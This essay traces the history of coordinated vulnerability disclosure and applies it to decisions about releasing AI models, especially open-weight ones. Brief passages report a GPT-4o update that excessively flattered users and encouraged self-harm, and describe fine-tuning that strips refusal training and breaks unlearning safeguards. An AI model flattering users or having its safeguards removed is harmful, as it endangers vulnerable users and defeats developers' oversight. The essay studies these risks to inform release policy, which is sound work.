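# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for restraint in releasing AI models

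## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and how does it compare with releasing an AI model?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way security researchers handle a flaw they find in someone else's software or hardware. The researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the flaw. Researchers settled on this practice only after a long dispute, in which many argued for publishing flaws at once. AI developers now face a seemingly similar choice. A company whose model could help someone break into computers or make a pathogen has to decide who gets the model, in what order, and whether to release it to the public at all. Several developers and researchers have treated the security practice as a precedent for restraint.

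### One flaw, day by day

Suppose a small company sells a program that some 4,000 law firms run on their own servers so that clients can upload documents. The program does not check file names, and a file with a carefully constructed name lands outside its proper folder, where it can overwrite parts of the program itself. This is a vulnerability, which *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The company is the vendor, which makes the product and can repair it. The flaw and the dates below are invented, but the steps are standard.

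On day 0 an independent researcher, testing a copy on her own machine, notices the misplaced file. She writes a twenty-line script that uses the weakness to take over her test server. The script is an exploit, and researchers would call it a proof of concept because its only purpose is to show that the flaw is real. She doesn't touch any law firm's server, which matches the advice in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The guide recommends that vendors limit researchers to the least exploitation that will confirm a flaw.

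On day 1 she finds the vendor's security contact on its website and sends a private report with a summary, the affected version and the script. She adds that she will publish on day 90, a common deadline. If she had found no contact or received no answer, she could have gone to a coordinator, an organization that passes reports between finders and vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988 and employed Householder and colleagues. A coordinator can set its own deadline. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, unless circumstances are unusual.

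The vendor acknowledges the report on day 3, within the two to three business days that CISA gives as an example. The two sides are now under an embargo, during which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret. By day 8 an engineer has reproduced the problem and ranked it as urgent, ahead of the new features the company had planned. The engineer then has to correct the file-name check, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and make sure the correction does not break uploads for paying customers. On day 40 the vendor sends the researcher a draft fix. She finds that a variant of her script still works, so the engineer revises it.

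On day 55 the vendor releases the patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. It also publishes an advisory, a public notice that gives the affected versions, the severity, the remedy, a catalog number for the flaw and, if she agrees, the researcher's name. The researcher posts a short notice the same morning. Finders often aim to publish at the same time as the vendor, and CERT/CC observes that near-simultaneous publication is quite common. She holds back the script because most of the 4,000 firms have not yet installed the patch. On day 85 she publishes the full technical details.

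By then the vendor has fixed the flaw, but any firm that has not updated is still exposed. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides the process into six phases, from discovery to deployment, and the people who run the software carry out the last one. Neither the finder nor the vendor can do it for them unless the product updates itself.

### The same flaw under three policies

The researcher could have chosen otherwise on day 0, and each choice would have put different people at risk.

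Under non-disclosure, she either tells no one or signs a non-disclosure agreement with the vendor. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, vendors sometimes prefer this to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders hope that attackers will never find a flaw that nobody mentions. The law firms then carry the whole risk without knowing it. If a criminal discovers the file-name trick in month seven, there may be no patch, and no firm will have had a reason to look for one. The vendor might fix the flaw quietly in a routine update, but CISA advises against this because customers are far less likely to install an update if they aren't told what it fixes. It is hard to establish how often non-disclosure ends badly because, as CERT/CC points out, the flaws are hidden by definition.

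Under full disclosure, she posts everything on day 0, including the script, perhaps without telling the vendor. Until the vendor produces a patch, any attacker who can run twenty lines of code can break into any of the 4,000 firms. With angry customers calling, the vendor may have a patch by day 12. But the firms also know about the danger, so a cautious one can take its upload page offline that afternoon, and other researchers can check whether the claim is true. Supporters of full disclosure also want customers to be able to demand repairs and make informed choices about what to buy next.

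Under coordinated disclosure, the firms don't know about the flaw for 55 days, just as under non-disclosure, and a criminal who finds it in that time can attack all of them. After day 55, the firms at risk are those that are slow to update, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the vendor changed. The researcher also takes some risk, because companies have responded to reports of defects with legal threats. CISA therefore recommends that vendors offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the stated rules.

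Which policy does the least harm depends on facts that nobody knows on day 0. Secrecy does no harm if no one else would ever find the flaw, but if attackers already have it, every day of secrecy helps them and keeps the firms from defending themselves. Coordinated disclosure relies on the vendor finishing a patch before someone malicious finds the flaw. Householder and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that neither telling everyone at once nor telling no one ever is "socially optimal". They describe the middle course only as a reasonable balance of interests and the best approach found so far.

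People used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". Vendors called researchers irresponsible for publishing before a patch existed, and researchers said the same of vendors who took too long to patch. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in 2010. CERT/CC also prefers "coordinated" because it implies no judgment of either side.

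### What kind of rule this is

The researcher in the story above waited until day 55 because she was following a norm, not because anything forced her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as informal rules that govern behavior in groups and are sustained by shared expectations about what people should do. It includes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. A researcher would have little reason to wait if she thought her peers published on day 0, and she would lose nothing by publishing first if she thought they didn't care. Norms differ from habits in that people are held accountable for breaking them, so her colleagues may blame her if she publishes recklessly.

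The first condition seems to hold. Householder and colleagues report a survey, run as part of a US Commerce Department process, in which 92% of the security researchers who responded said they took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. The true share may well be lower, because people who answer a government-convened survey on cooperation are probably more cooperative than other researchers.

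Law and contract play some part in disclosure, mostly on the vendor's side. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to maintain a disclosure policy, and a US directive puts a similar duty on civilian federal agencies. An independent finder who published without waiting would breach neither. Anti-hacking laws can apply to how she tested a product, which is a separate matter from when she publishes. Contracts bind her only if she accepts one, typically by joining a bug bounty program, in which a vendor pays for reports made under its rules. Most such programs leave publication to the vendor's discretion, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). Outside those programs, a finder keeps quiet during an embargo largely because of what she expects of her peers and what they expect of her.

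### Why published weights cannot come back

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and modify it.

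Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and every existing copy would have kept working even if OpenAI had taken down its own page.

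The developer also loses its other controls. It cannot see who is using the model or cut off a user who abuses it. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so anyone with the weights can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard in the weights, but a user can train the model further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose. Some developers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have broken leading methods of this kind by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, although a user can still give the finished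 model the missing information.

Published exploit code can't be recalled either, but a patch protects each machine that installs it. Releasing a safer version of a model doesn't change existing copies of the earlier one, and people who want the dangerous version have no reason to update.

The decision matters more when open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other leading open-weight models did about as well.

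Because publishing a model's weights can't be undone, some developers release the model in stages first. The developer gives access to chosen groups, then to a wider public, watching how people use the model and adjusting its plans. It can still stop until it publishes the weights. Until recently, staged release was rare for open-weight models, or at least rarely documented. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and of six image and video generators, and found no mention of staged deployment. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access over the internet, and it published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, so it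 is the developer's own description of its conduct.

### Two uses of the comparison

People who apply disclosure practice to AI may have either of two quite different things in mind.

One parallel to coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the reporting of flaws in AI systems. Someone who discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, has to decide whether to tell the developer or post it online. The developer's role is almost the same as a software vendor's, and the jailbreak is close to an exploit. But the parallel is inexact. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that everyone expects a machine-learning system to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one misfiled email but a good deal from a repeatable way to get past the filter, and there is no sharp line between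 the two. Fixing the flaw may also require retraining the model, whereas a software vendor would correct a few lines of code.

The channels for such reports are new. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers did not know where to send a report. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and a person whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead.

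The other use, and the subject here, concerns whether and when to release a model that can itself cause harm. OpenAI drew this comparison as early as 2019, when it described withholding the full version of its text generator GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Such a model may be dangerous precisely because it works as its developer intended, for example if it is good at finding ways into other people's computers. The developer created the hazard, is usually the first to learn of it, and alone decides who gets access. There may be no vendor to warn, since the people at risk could be all software users, or anyone who can catch a disease. The parties to coordinated disclosure also assume that the flaw will be published and argue over when, whereas a developer can keep a model's weights private permanently.

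Most people who found software vulnerabilities came to follow a norm of withholding details they were free to publish, often for months and often without pay. A developer that delays a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and the peers who might criticize it for releasing too soon are largely those same competitors. Why did the security norm hold, and would the same causes lead AI developers to delay releases?

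## How did security researchers move from publishing flaws at once to warning vendors first?

Security researchers reported flaws privately to vendors before they began publishing them at once. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, uses this history to dispute the common account that hackers first published every flaw they found and later matured enough to warn the vendor. Researchers took up full disclosure in the 1990s because they believed vendors were ignoring private reports. A series of bargains followed, few of them formal, over who would decide the publication date. When researchers went back to warning vendors first, they kept the option of publishing if the vendor did not act.

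### Secrecy came first

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself onto several thousand computers. According to Duo, it got in through weak passwords and known flaws. CERT/CC opened the same year and became a clearinghouse for reports of security flaws. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that people who found a flaw sent it to CERT/CC, whose staff verified it, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready.

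Insiders also traded details of flaws on Zardoz, a late-1980s mailing list open only to a select group of security specialists. Even there, nervous members only hinted at new bugs. Some subscribers argued that the list was useful only if everyone explained exactly how to exploit each hole, while others feared that the instructions would leak.

This arrangement gave vendors time and spared them bad press. It gave finders somewhere to send reports and an assurance that the public would eventually hear about the flaw. But because CERT/CC waited for the fix, a vendor could delay publication indefinitely by not writing one. Schneier recalled flaws that went unfixed for years, vendors that threatened researchers, and smear campaigns against people who had announced a flaw without giving the details. He was arguing for full disclosure and gave no count of neglected reports. CERT/CC's decision in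 2000 to stop waiting for patches lends his complaint some support.

### Publishing as pressure

Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws, on November 5, 1993. At first nobody screened the messages, so a finder could post a flaw in full without waiting for an intermediary to turn it into a vague advisory. The list's first archived message took its subject line from a recent CERT advisory, according to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of how hackers became security professionals. The first person to reply praised the poster for giving exactly the information they had wanted "without a bunch of legal noise".

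System administrators used the list to check their own machines, and people wrote in from NASA as well as from hackers' private domains. Hackers used it to earn a reputation, and some dropped their pseudonyms to take credit for their work. The list put unwanted pressure on vendors, because reporters read it too and a company whose flaw appeared there had to hurry out a patch.

Bugtraq was more orderly than its critics supposed. Chasin began moderating it in 1995 to reduce noise, and moderation later kept out credit card numbers and booby-trapped exploits. Jeremy Rauch wrote in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that the list had always encouraged posters to notify the vendor before sending in details, and that many did. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq by then, so he had an interest in making it look respectable. But his account suggests that even committed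 supporters of full disclosure saw no conflict between warning a vendor and then publishing. They objected to letting the vendor decide when, or whether, the details came out.

Rauch mainly argued that the person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it. He wrote that attackers had sometimes held an exploit for months or years before anyone told the vendor, and that other exploits had surfaced between the report and the patch. He also claimed that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the allotted space can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. He wrote that new exploits of this kind had fallen from about ten a week to a trickle. This was too hopeful, since Cencini, Yu and Chan (2005) reported in *Software Vulnerabilities* that buffer overflows still accounted for most exploits, including three of the worst worms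 of the intervening years.

Some hackers released working tools as well as describing flaws, because vendors often dismissed the flaws as theoretical. The L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, quoted Microsoft on its website calling a vulnerability "entirely theoretical" and added its own slogan, "making the theoretical practical since 1992". In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Although a working tool was hard to dismiss, Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. The L0pht meanwhile kept improving L0phtCrack, a program for breaking weak Windows passwords.

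That summer Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three hackers who were among the company's loudest critics. One of them, Yobie Benjamin, called it a good first effort. Peiter Zatko of the L0pht, known as Mudge, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes because the Microsoft people "were so not getting it".

The campaign grew more theatrical. The Cult of the Dead Cow, another hacker group, released Back Orifice, which let people with little skill control someone else's Windows computer remotely, with or without the owner's consent. When Microsoft issued a press release about it in 1998, the group answered that the company wanted customers to blame hackers for the holes in its own product. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman treat the tool as a bid for press coverage as much as a piece of software. The tool also gave many people a ready-made means of attack.

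Within a few years, hackers and software vendors were working together. The L0pht merged into @stake, a security firm, in 2000. Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority in 2002, and the company hired hackers. One of them, Window Snyder from @stake, started a Microsoft conference for hackers like her former colleagues. Many hackers, who had wanted vendors to take flaws seriously, were now paid to find them, and Microsoft gained staff who could find its flaws before outsiders did.

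It is uncertain how much of this change the hackers caused. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* is the fullest account. It draws on archives and dozens of interviews, and a participant writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog praised it as a faithful history, but relying on hackers' memories may overstate their influence. Gates's announcement also followed a year of destructive worms, and the research firm Gartner had by then advised companies to abandon Microsoft's web server. The dot-com boom and the attacks of September 11, 2001 brought more money and official attention to security. Goerzen and Coleman mention both, and argue that hackers were well placed to benefit because they had already established their credibility.

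### The first written terms

In the late 1990s, some researchers began to state in writing how long they would wait before publishing a flaw. In 1999 Nomad Mobile Research Centre, a hacker group, promised vendors a month's notice of the most serious flaws and a week's notice of others. Russ Cooper, who ran NTBugtraq, a mailing list for flaws in Microsoft's Windows NT, published his terms in July 1999. He gave a vendor 48 hours to confirm a flaw or explain why it could not, and would then delay publication for at most 14 days (Shepherd, 2003, *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*).

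The best-known policy for warning vendors first, RFPolicy, came in June 2000 from a hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy. He had found serious flaws in Microsoft's web server, and a columnist later remembered him in eWeek's *Requiem for a Hacker* for treating vendors even-handedly. He wrote the policy partly because vendors kept complaining that they hadn't been given a chance, or appealing to an unwritten standard for advance notice. The vendor had five working days to answer a report, and then had to stay in touch at least once every five working days. As long as it did, the finder would hold off publishing while the two sides worked toward a joint announcement. If the vendor went silent for more than five working days, the finder was free to publish.

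RFPolicy set no date for the patch. A vendor with a hard problem could take months if it kept in contact with the finder, and the finder could easily tell whether the vendor was ignoring the report. Shepherd thought five days was too short, since a holiday or an illness could interrupt contact for longer. He also noted that the policy let the finder publish exploit code, so even a vendor that cooperated fully could have a working attack published alongside its patch. The two policies of 1999 are older than RFPolicy, although the University of Fribourg, which keeps an archive of documents from the dispute, calls RFPolicy the first attempt to formalize disclosure. Others used RFPolicy as a model. The documentation of ILIAS, an open-source learning platform, contains clauses with the same five-day rule and encourages maintainers to credit finders who follow them.

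CERT/CC moved toward the hackers' position four months later. Shawn Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that from October 9 the center would stop waiting for patches and publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, a rule it still follows. Supporters of full disclosure got the publication date that the old system lacked, and the center promised to credit finders by name. Vendors got a predictable period before publication and a coordinator willing to negotiate. CERT/CC continued to withhold exploit code.

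Hernan told the journalist Robert Lemos, in *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), that opinion was moving from both extremes toward the middle, and that he hoped to "build an ethos" for releasing vulnerability information. Both extremes still had supporters. In the week of the announcement, a Bulgarian researcher, Georgi Guninski, published a flaw in Microsoft's browser after giving the company 24 hours. Three months earlier, the security entrepreneur Marcus Ranum had urged an audience at the Black Hat conference to keep flaws secret, saying full disclosure was creating "armies of script kiddies", people who launch attacks with tools they could not have written.

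### "Information anarchy"

Ranum's argument gained a more powerful advocate in October 2001, when Scott Culp (2001), manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. By his estimate, five computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage in the past year. One of them, Code Red, had taken over more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Culp pointed out that all five worms exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some used the same file names and identical code to those in the instructions.

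He wanted anyone who found a flaw to tell the vendor, help with the patch, and then publish which products were affected and how to protect them, without explaining how to carry out an attack. He argued that an administrator could install a patch without knowing how to exploit the flaw, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also did not believe that publishing exploits frightened people into patching. In some cases patches had been available for a year before the worm arrived, and few users had installed them. He added that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers".

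According to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. The eWeek editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. In his reply, Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The curve rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an easy tool for exploiting it, and falls after the patch, though never to zero because many people don't install it. The total harm is the area under the curve, which he called the window of exposure. Keeping a flaw secret lowers the curve but may lengthen it if the vendor is in no hurry to fix the flaw. He thought eight years of full disclosure had turned an industry that belittled flaws into one that fixed them quickly.

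Yet Schneier and Culp agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. Schneier also believed in warning the vendor first, preferably by setting a publication date a few weeks away and keeping to it, and he thought it irresponsible and possibly criminal to hand out easy attack tools. Their differences were narrower. Culp did not say when a finder could give up on a vendor that never produced a patch. Schneier also wanted finders to be able to publish demonstration code, because without it vendors denied flaws and nobody could check a patch properly.

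The worms are better evidence for Culp's argument against publishing exploit code than for his argument for secrecy. When a worm contains published code, it is hard to deny that publication helped its author. But vendors had already patched the flaws the worms used, so a longer embargo would have protected nobody. The worms spread because people hadn't installed the patches. The worms are also no evidence of how many of those patches would have existed if vendors had never feared publication. Schneier's case has a similar weakness, since he had no figures for how fast vendors would have fixed flaws after a private warning with a firm deadline.

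Some researchers reached part of Culp's conclusion through experience. In 2002 David Litchfield demonstrated an exploit for Microsoft's database software at Black Hat. He later realized that his code might have been a template for Slammer, a worm that infected some 75,000 machines in minutes, and he began to doubt that publishing sample code was always worth the harm. Even Elias Levy (2001), Bugtraq's moderator, had called full disclosure "a necessary evil" shortly before Culp's essay appeared.

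### An attempt at a standard

In February 2002, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, who had ties to different camps, tried to write disclosure terms for everyone. Christey worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and Wysopal, a former member of the L0pht, worked at @stake. They submitted *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards.

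Under the draft, a vendor had to make itself easy to reach, accept reports from people who weren't its customers, and acknowledge each report within 7 days. It was supposed to fix the flaw within 30 days and had to give specific reasons if it could not. The finder was supposed to provide everything that would help reproduce the flaw and to grant extensions to a vendor acting in good faith. After the patch came out, the vendor could ask for a grace period of up to 30 days, in which the finder would withhold details useful to attackers while customers updated. The vendor had to credit a finder who followed the process but could choose whether to credit one who did not. If the vendor missed its deadline without good reason, the finder could go to a coordinator and announce the flaw.

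Christey and Wysopal soon withdrew the draft. Christey explained in a mailing-list message of December 2002 that many members of the IETF's security advisory group doubted that a body for technical protocols should adopt "human practices". They considered other organizations for the draft, including FIRST (an association of incident-response teams), but found none with the same international reach and open process as the IETF.

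The content would have been disputed in any forum. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments. Even the basic rule of 30 days' notice was too long for some researchers and administrators and too short for some vendors. Christey had defended the figure on Bugtraq that August, but admitted that he knew of no good statistics on how long vendors needed.

A private coalition moved faster. Culp had announced it in November 2001 to put his ideas into practice, and it became the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). Its members were software vendors and commercial research firms, including @stake. Microsoft proposed a 30-day period of secrecy. By the time of Cencini and colleagues' 2005 survey, the OIS had issued a second version of its guidelines. Vendors and security firms could agree on terms through the OIS, but independent finders were not represented. Christey complained that the OIS offered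 no open discussion. He had a similar worry about the White House's growing interest in the subject, because many people who found flaws were neither professionals nor Americans.

Paid access made outsiders more suspicious of such groups. Internet Security Systems, a large security firm, told its paying subscribers about a flaw one day after it told the vendor. Shepherd observed that an attacker could subscribe too. According to Schneier, CERT/CC also gave paying subscribers early notice. Levy expected open-source developers to do badly under any form of limited disclosure, because anyone can see from a change to open-source code where the flaw was. He assumed that such groups would leave these developers out.

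### Why Microsoft dropped "responsible"

Although the IETF draft failed, researchers and vendors became better at working together. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He met about 15 other specialists at Microsoft's headquarters, and several vendors released patches on the same day, though the details leaked soon afterward. Some critics still said he should have told the public at once.

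By then the usual name for this conduct was responsible disclosure, and many researchers resented the name. Duo defines it as telling only the vendor about a flaw until the vendor issues a patch. Taken literally, that made a researcher irresponsible if she published after the vendor had ignored her for a year, though the vendor had broken no rule. Christey and Wysopal had tried to use the term neutrally, for a formal process with duties on both sides, but others used it to classify people. In November 2001 Cooper proposed treating anyone who stayed outside his disclosure forum as a "black hat", or malicious hacker. Shepherd thought this kind of blacklisting might be the only deterrent available, because no law punished irresponsible disclosure.

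Microsoft switched to the term "coordinated" in 2010, shortly after the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy angered the company by publishing a Windows flaw before a patch was available. The new policy still asked finders to report flaws privately and to publish alongside the vendor's update, but it accepted that someone should issue an advisory with limited details if the vendor did not respond. Researchers gained a name that did not insult them, and Microsoft acknowledged that a public warning could properly come before a patch. Microsoft still preferred that researchers wait, and it did not accept a fixed deadline.

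### Deadlines, standards and laws

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for flaws in any company's software and publish them on a fixed date, whether or not a patch is ready. Early in 2015 Google released the details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Under RFPolicy or the IETF draft, a vendor about to release a patch could have expected an extension. Vendors now faced a finder with enough money and lawyers to enforce its own terms on all of them.

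In 2014 a different body published the kind of formal standard that Christey and Wysopal had wanted, ISO/IEC 29147. Microsoft helped to develop it. It tells vendors how to receive reports of vulnerabilities, how to distribute information about the fix, and what that information should contain. Most of the legal duties that governments have added since, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the US directive to federal agencies, also deal with the vendor's part of the process. Researchers in the 1990s who could not find out where to send a report, or who heard nothing back, would have welcomed these measures, but none of them settles how long a researcher should wait before publishing.

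Researchers could still publish flaws immediately throughout this period. In 2002, the security company Symantec bought SecurityFocus and with it the Bugtraq mailing list. That same year, Len Rose started a new list, Full Disclosure, for people who did not want a vendor in charge of the discussion. John Cartwright later took it over, followed by Gordon Lyon, who restarted it on his own site. An anti-security movement in the hacker underground also opposed the practice of full disclosure and wanted to keep exploits out of public view altogether. Most researchers who gave vendors advance warning rejected that kind of secrecy too. Their written policies, from RFPolicy to Project Zero's, allowed them to publish without a patch, and vendors that let the time run out had to expect publication.

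## How long should a flaw stay secret, and do deadlines protect users?

Researchers who agreed to warn vendors first still disagreed about how long to give them. CERT/CC gave 45 days and Project Zero gave 90, while some open-source security mailing lists accept an embargo of at most 14 days. Whoever sets the deadline has to guess how quickly the vendor can write a patch and how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. An embargo that is too short makes the details public before the patch is ready, but during one that is too long, an attacker may find the flaw.

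Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, shows how hard it is to guess when someone else will find the same flaw. It sat in the code for a little over two years before anyone reported it. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). A finder who judged by the two years without a report would have thought a long embargo safe.

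### The economic case for a deadline

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu presented an influential model of the problem in 2004, which Ozment summarizes in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). In the model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC tells the vendor what day it will publish the flaw. The vendor would rather write the patch slowly, because hurrying costs money, but the chance that an attacker has found the flaw grows every day.

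In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a vendor with no deadline takes longer to release a patch than is good for its users. The best deadline is therefore earlier than the vendor would like, and the coordinator has to publish the flaw on that day even if the patch isn't ready. Some users will suffer attacks as a result. Arora, Telang and Xu accept those losses because a vendor that believes the threat works faster, which leaves attackers less time to find the flaw before it is patched. Their conclusion holds even if some users never install the patch.

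Ozment objects that they did not weigh the losses from early publication against the actual chance that an attacker would find the flaw. If that chance is tiny, a coordinator who publishes early puts users at risk to guard against a discovery that would seldom have happened.

In another model from the same period, Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan found that the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software, so a coordinator should set it case by case. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will patch it. Most published policies fix the deadline at a round number rather than setting it case by case. A round number is easy to announce and leaves the vendor little to bargain over, which matters to a finder who deals with many vendors.

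### Do vendors hurry?

Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan, Yubao Yang and another colleague, also looked for evidence by comparing flaws that finders published at once with flaws they reported privately. By Ozment's account, immediate publication led vendors to patch sooner and made them more likely to patch at all. It also increased attacks on the flaw, so users may have been worse off overall.

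The finding about patching speed is less certain than it sounds. A blogger at Shape of Code (2016) took data that Arora and his colleagues had released on flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database from 2001 to 2003, and plotted the share that remained unpatched over time. The unadjusted curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But the plot can't show whether that belief is true either, because the people who find flaws don't choose at random when to publish. A researcher may go public because a vendor is slow, and publication would then be associated with slow patching even if it helped.

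*A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* draws on records kept by the finders themselves. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen searched a public archive of 36,191 exploits for entries that mentioned contacting or disclosing to someone, then reviewed the 4,867 matches by hand. Most dated from the late 2000s and early 2010s. In many cases the vendor answered and released a patch, and the finder then published. But vendors who ignored reports or refused to act on them were still a problem a decade after RFPolicy.

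A log from 2011 records a case that went wrong even though the vendor was polite. The finder reported a flaw on October 11, a day after discovering it, and the vendor replied the same day and asked for the exploit. On November 9 the vendor updated the product, but the exploit still worked. The finder heard nothing more and published the exploit a month later. With a deadline, the vendor would have known when to expect publication, but the deadline could not have made the patch any better.

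These logs come from people who ended up publishing an exploit, and they record only the finder's side, so they probably overstate how often vendors behaved badly. They are better evidence that finders still needed a way to pressure vendors long after disclosure policies had become common.

### What attackers gain from publication

A deadline is a threat only until it passes, after which the finder has to publish, and the evidence on the effects of publishing is less favorable to deadlines. In *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2012) compared attacks on fully published flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. When flaws were fully published, attacks spread faster and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. Finders decide which flaws to publish in full, so the two groups may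 have differed in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if attackers use published advisories.

Publishing flaws also seems to do less to get patches installed than supporters of full disclosure hoped. The security firms Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently, as Help Net Security reported in *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. The study covered only exploited flaws, so it can't show how often published exploit code goes unused. Still, it supports Culp's old argument that frightening administrators does not get machines patched.

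If vendors respond to the threat of publication, and users suffer when a finder publishes an unpatched flaw, the ideal deadline is one that vendors almost always meet. The share of flaws that Project Zero has had to publish unpatched would be a good test of its 90-day deadline. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero doesn't give that figure in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), the team's latest statement of its terms, so we can't tell from it whether the old deadline was about right or already too generous.

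### Would silence be better?

In 2004, Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, questioned whether researchers should report most flaws at all. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she tells the vendor, it will release a patch and an advisory. Attackers will learn of the flaw from these and attack machines whose owners have been slow to update. Rescorla called the cost of those attacks C_pub.

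If she says nothing, there are two possibilities. Perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw, and it costs nothing. Or an attacker finds it and uses it in private for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices. The vendor then patches it, and the public attacks follow as they would have done anyway. Writing p for the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, Rescorla showed that reporting it lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

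p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This condition is demanding because p has to be above 50% if private attacks do as much damage as the public ones that come later, and above 80% if they do a quarter as much. Rescorla thought private attacks probably did less damage than public ones, because fewer people know the secret and a large campaign would soon expose it. He also favored the case for reporting by assuming that anyone who rediscovered the flaw would be an attacker.

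He then tried to estimate p from the rate at which people were finding flaws. If researchers were depleting a limited supply, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer over the years. He examined four operating systems and 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002, and saw no clear sign of this. On the most favorable reading, it took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws in a program. He concluded that the supply was effectively endless, so two people would seldom find the same flaw, and removing one would hardly make the program safer.

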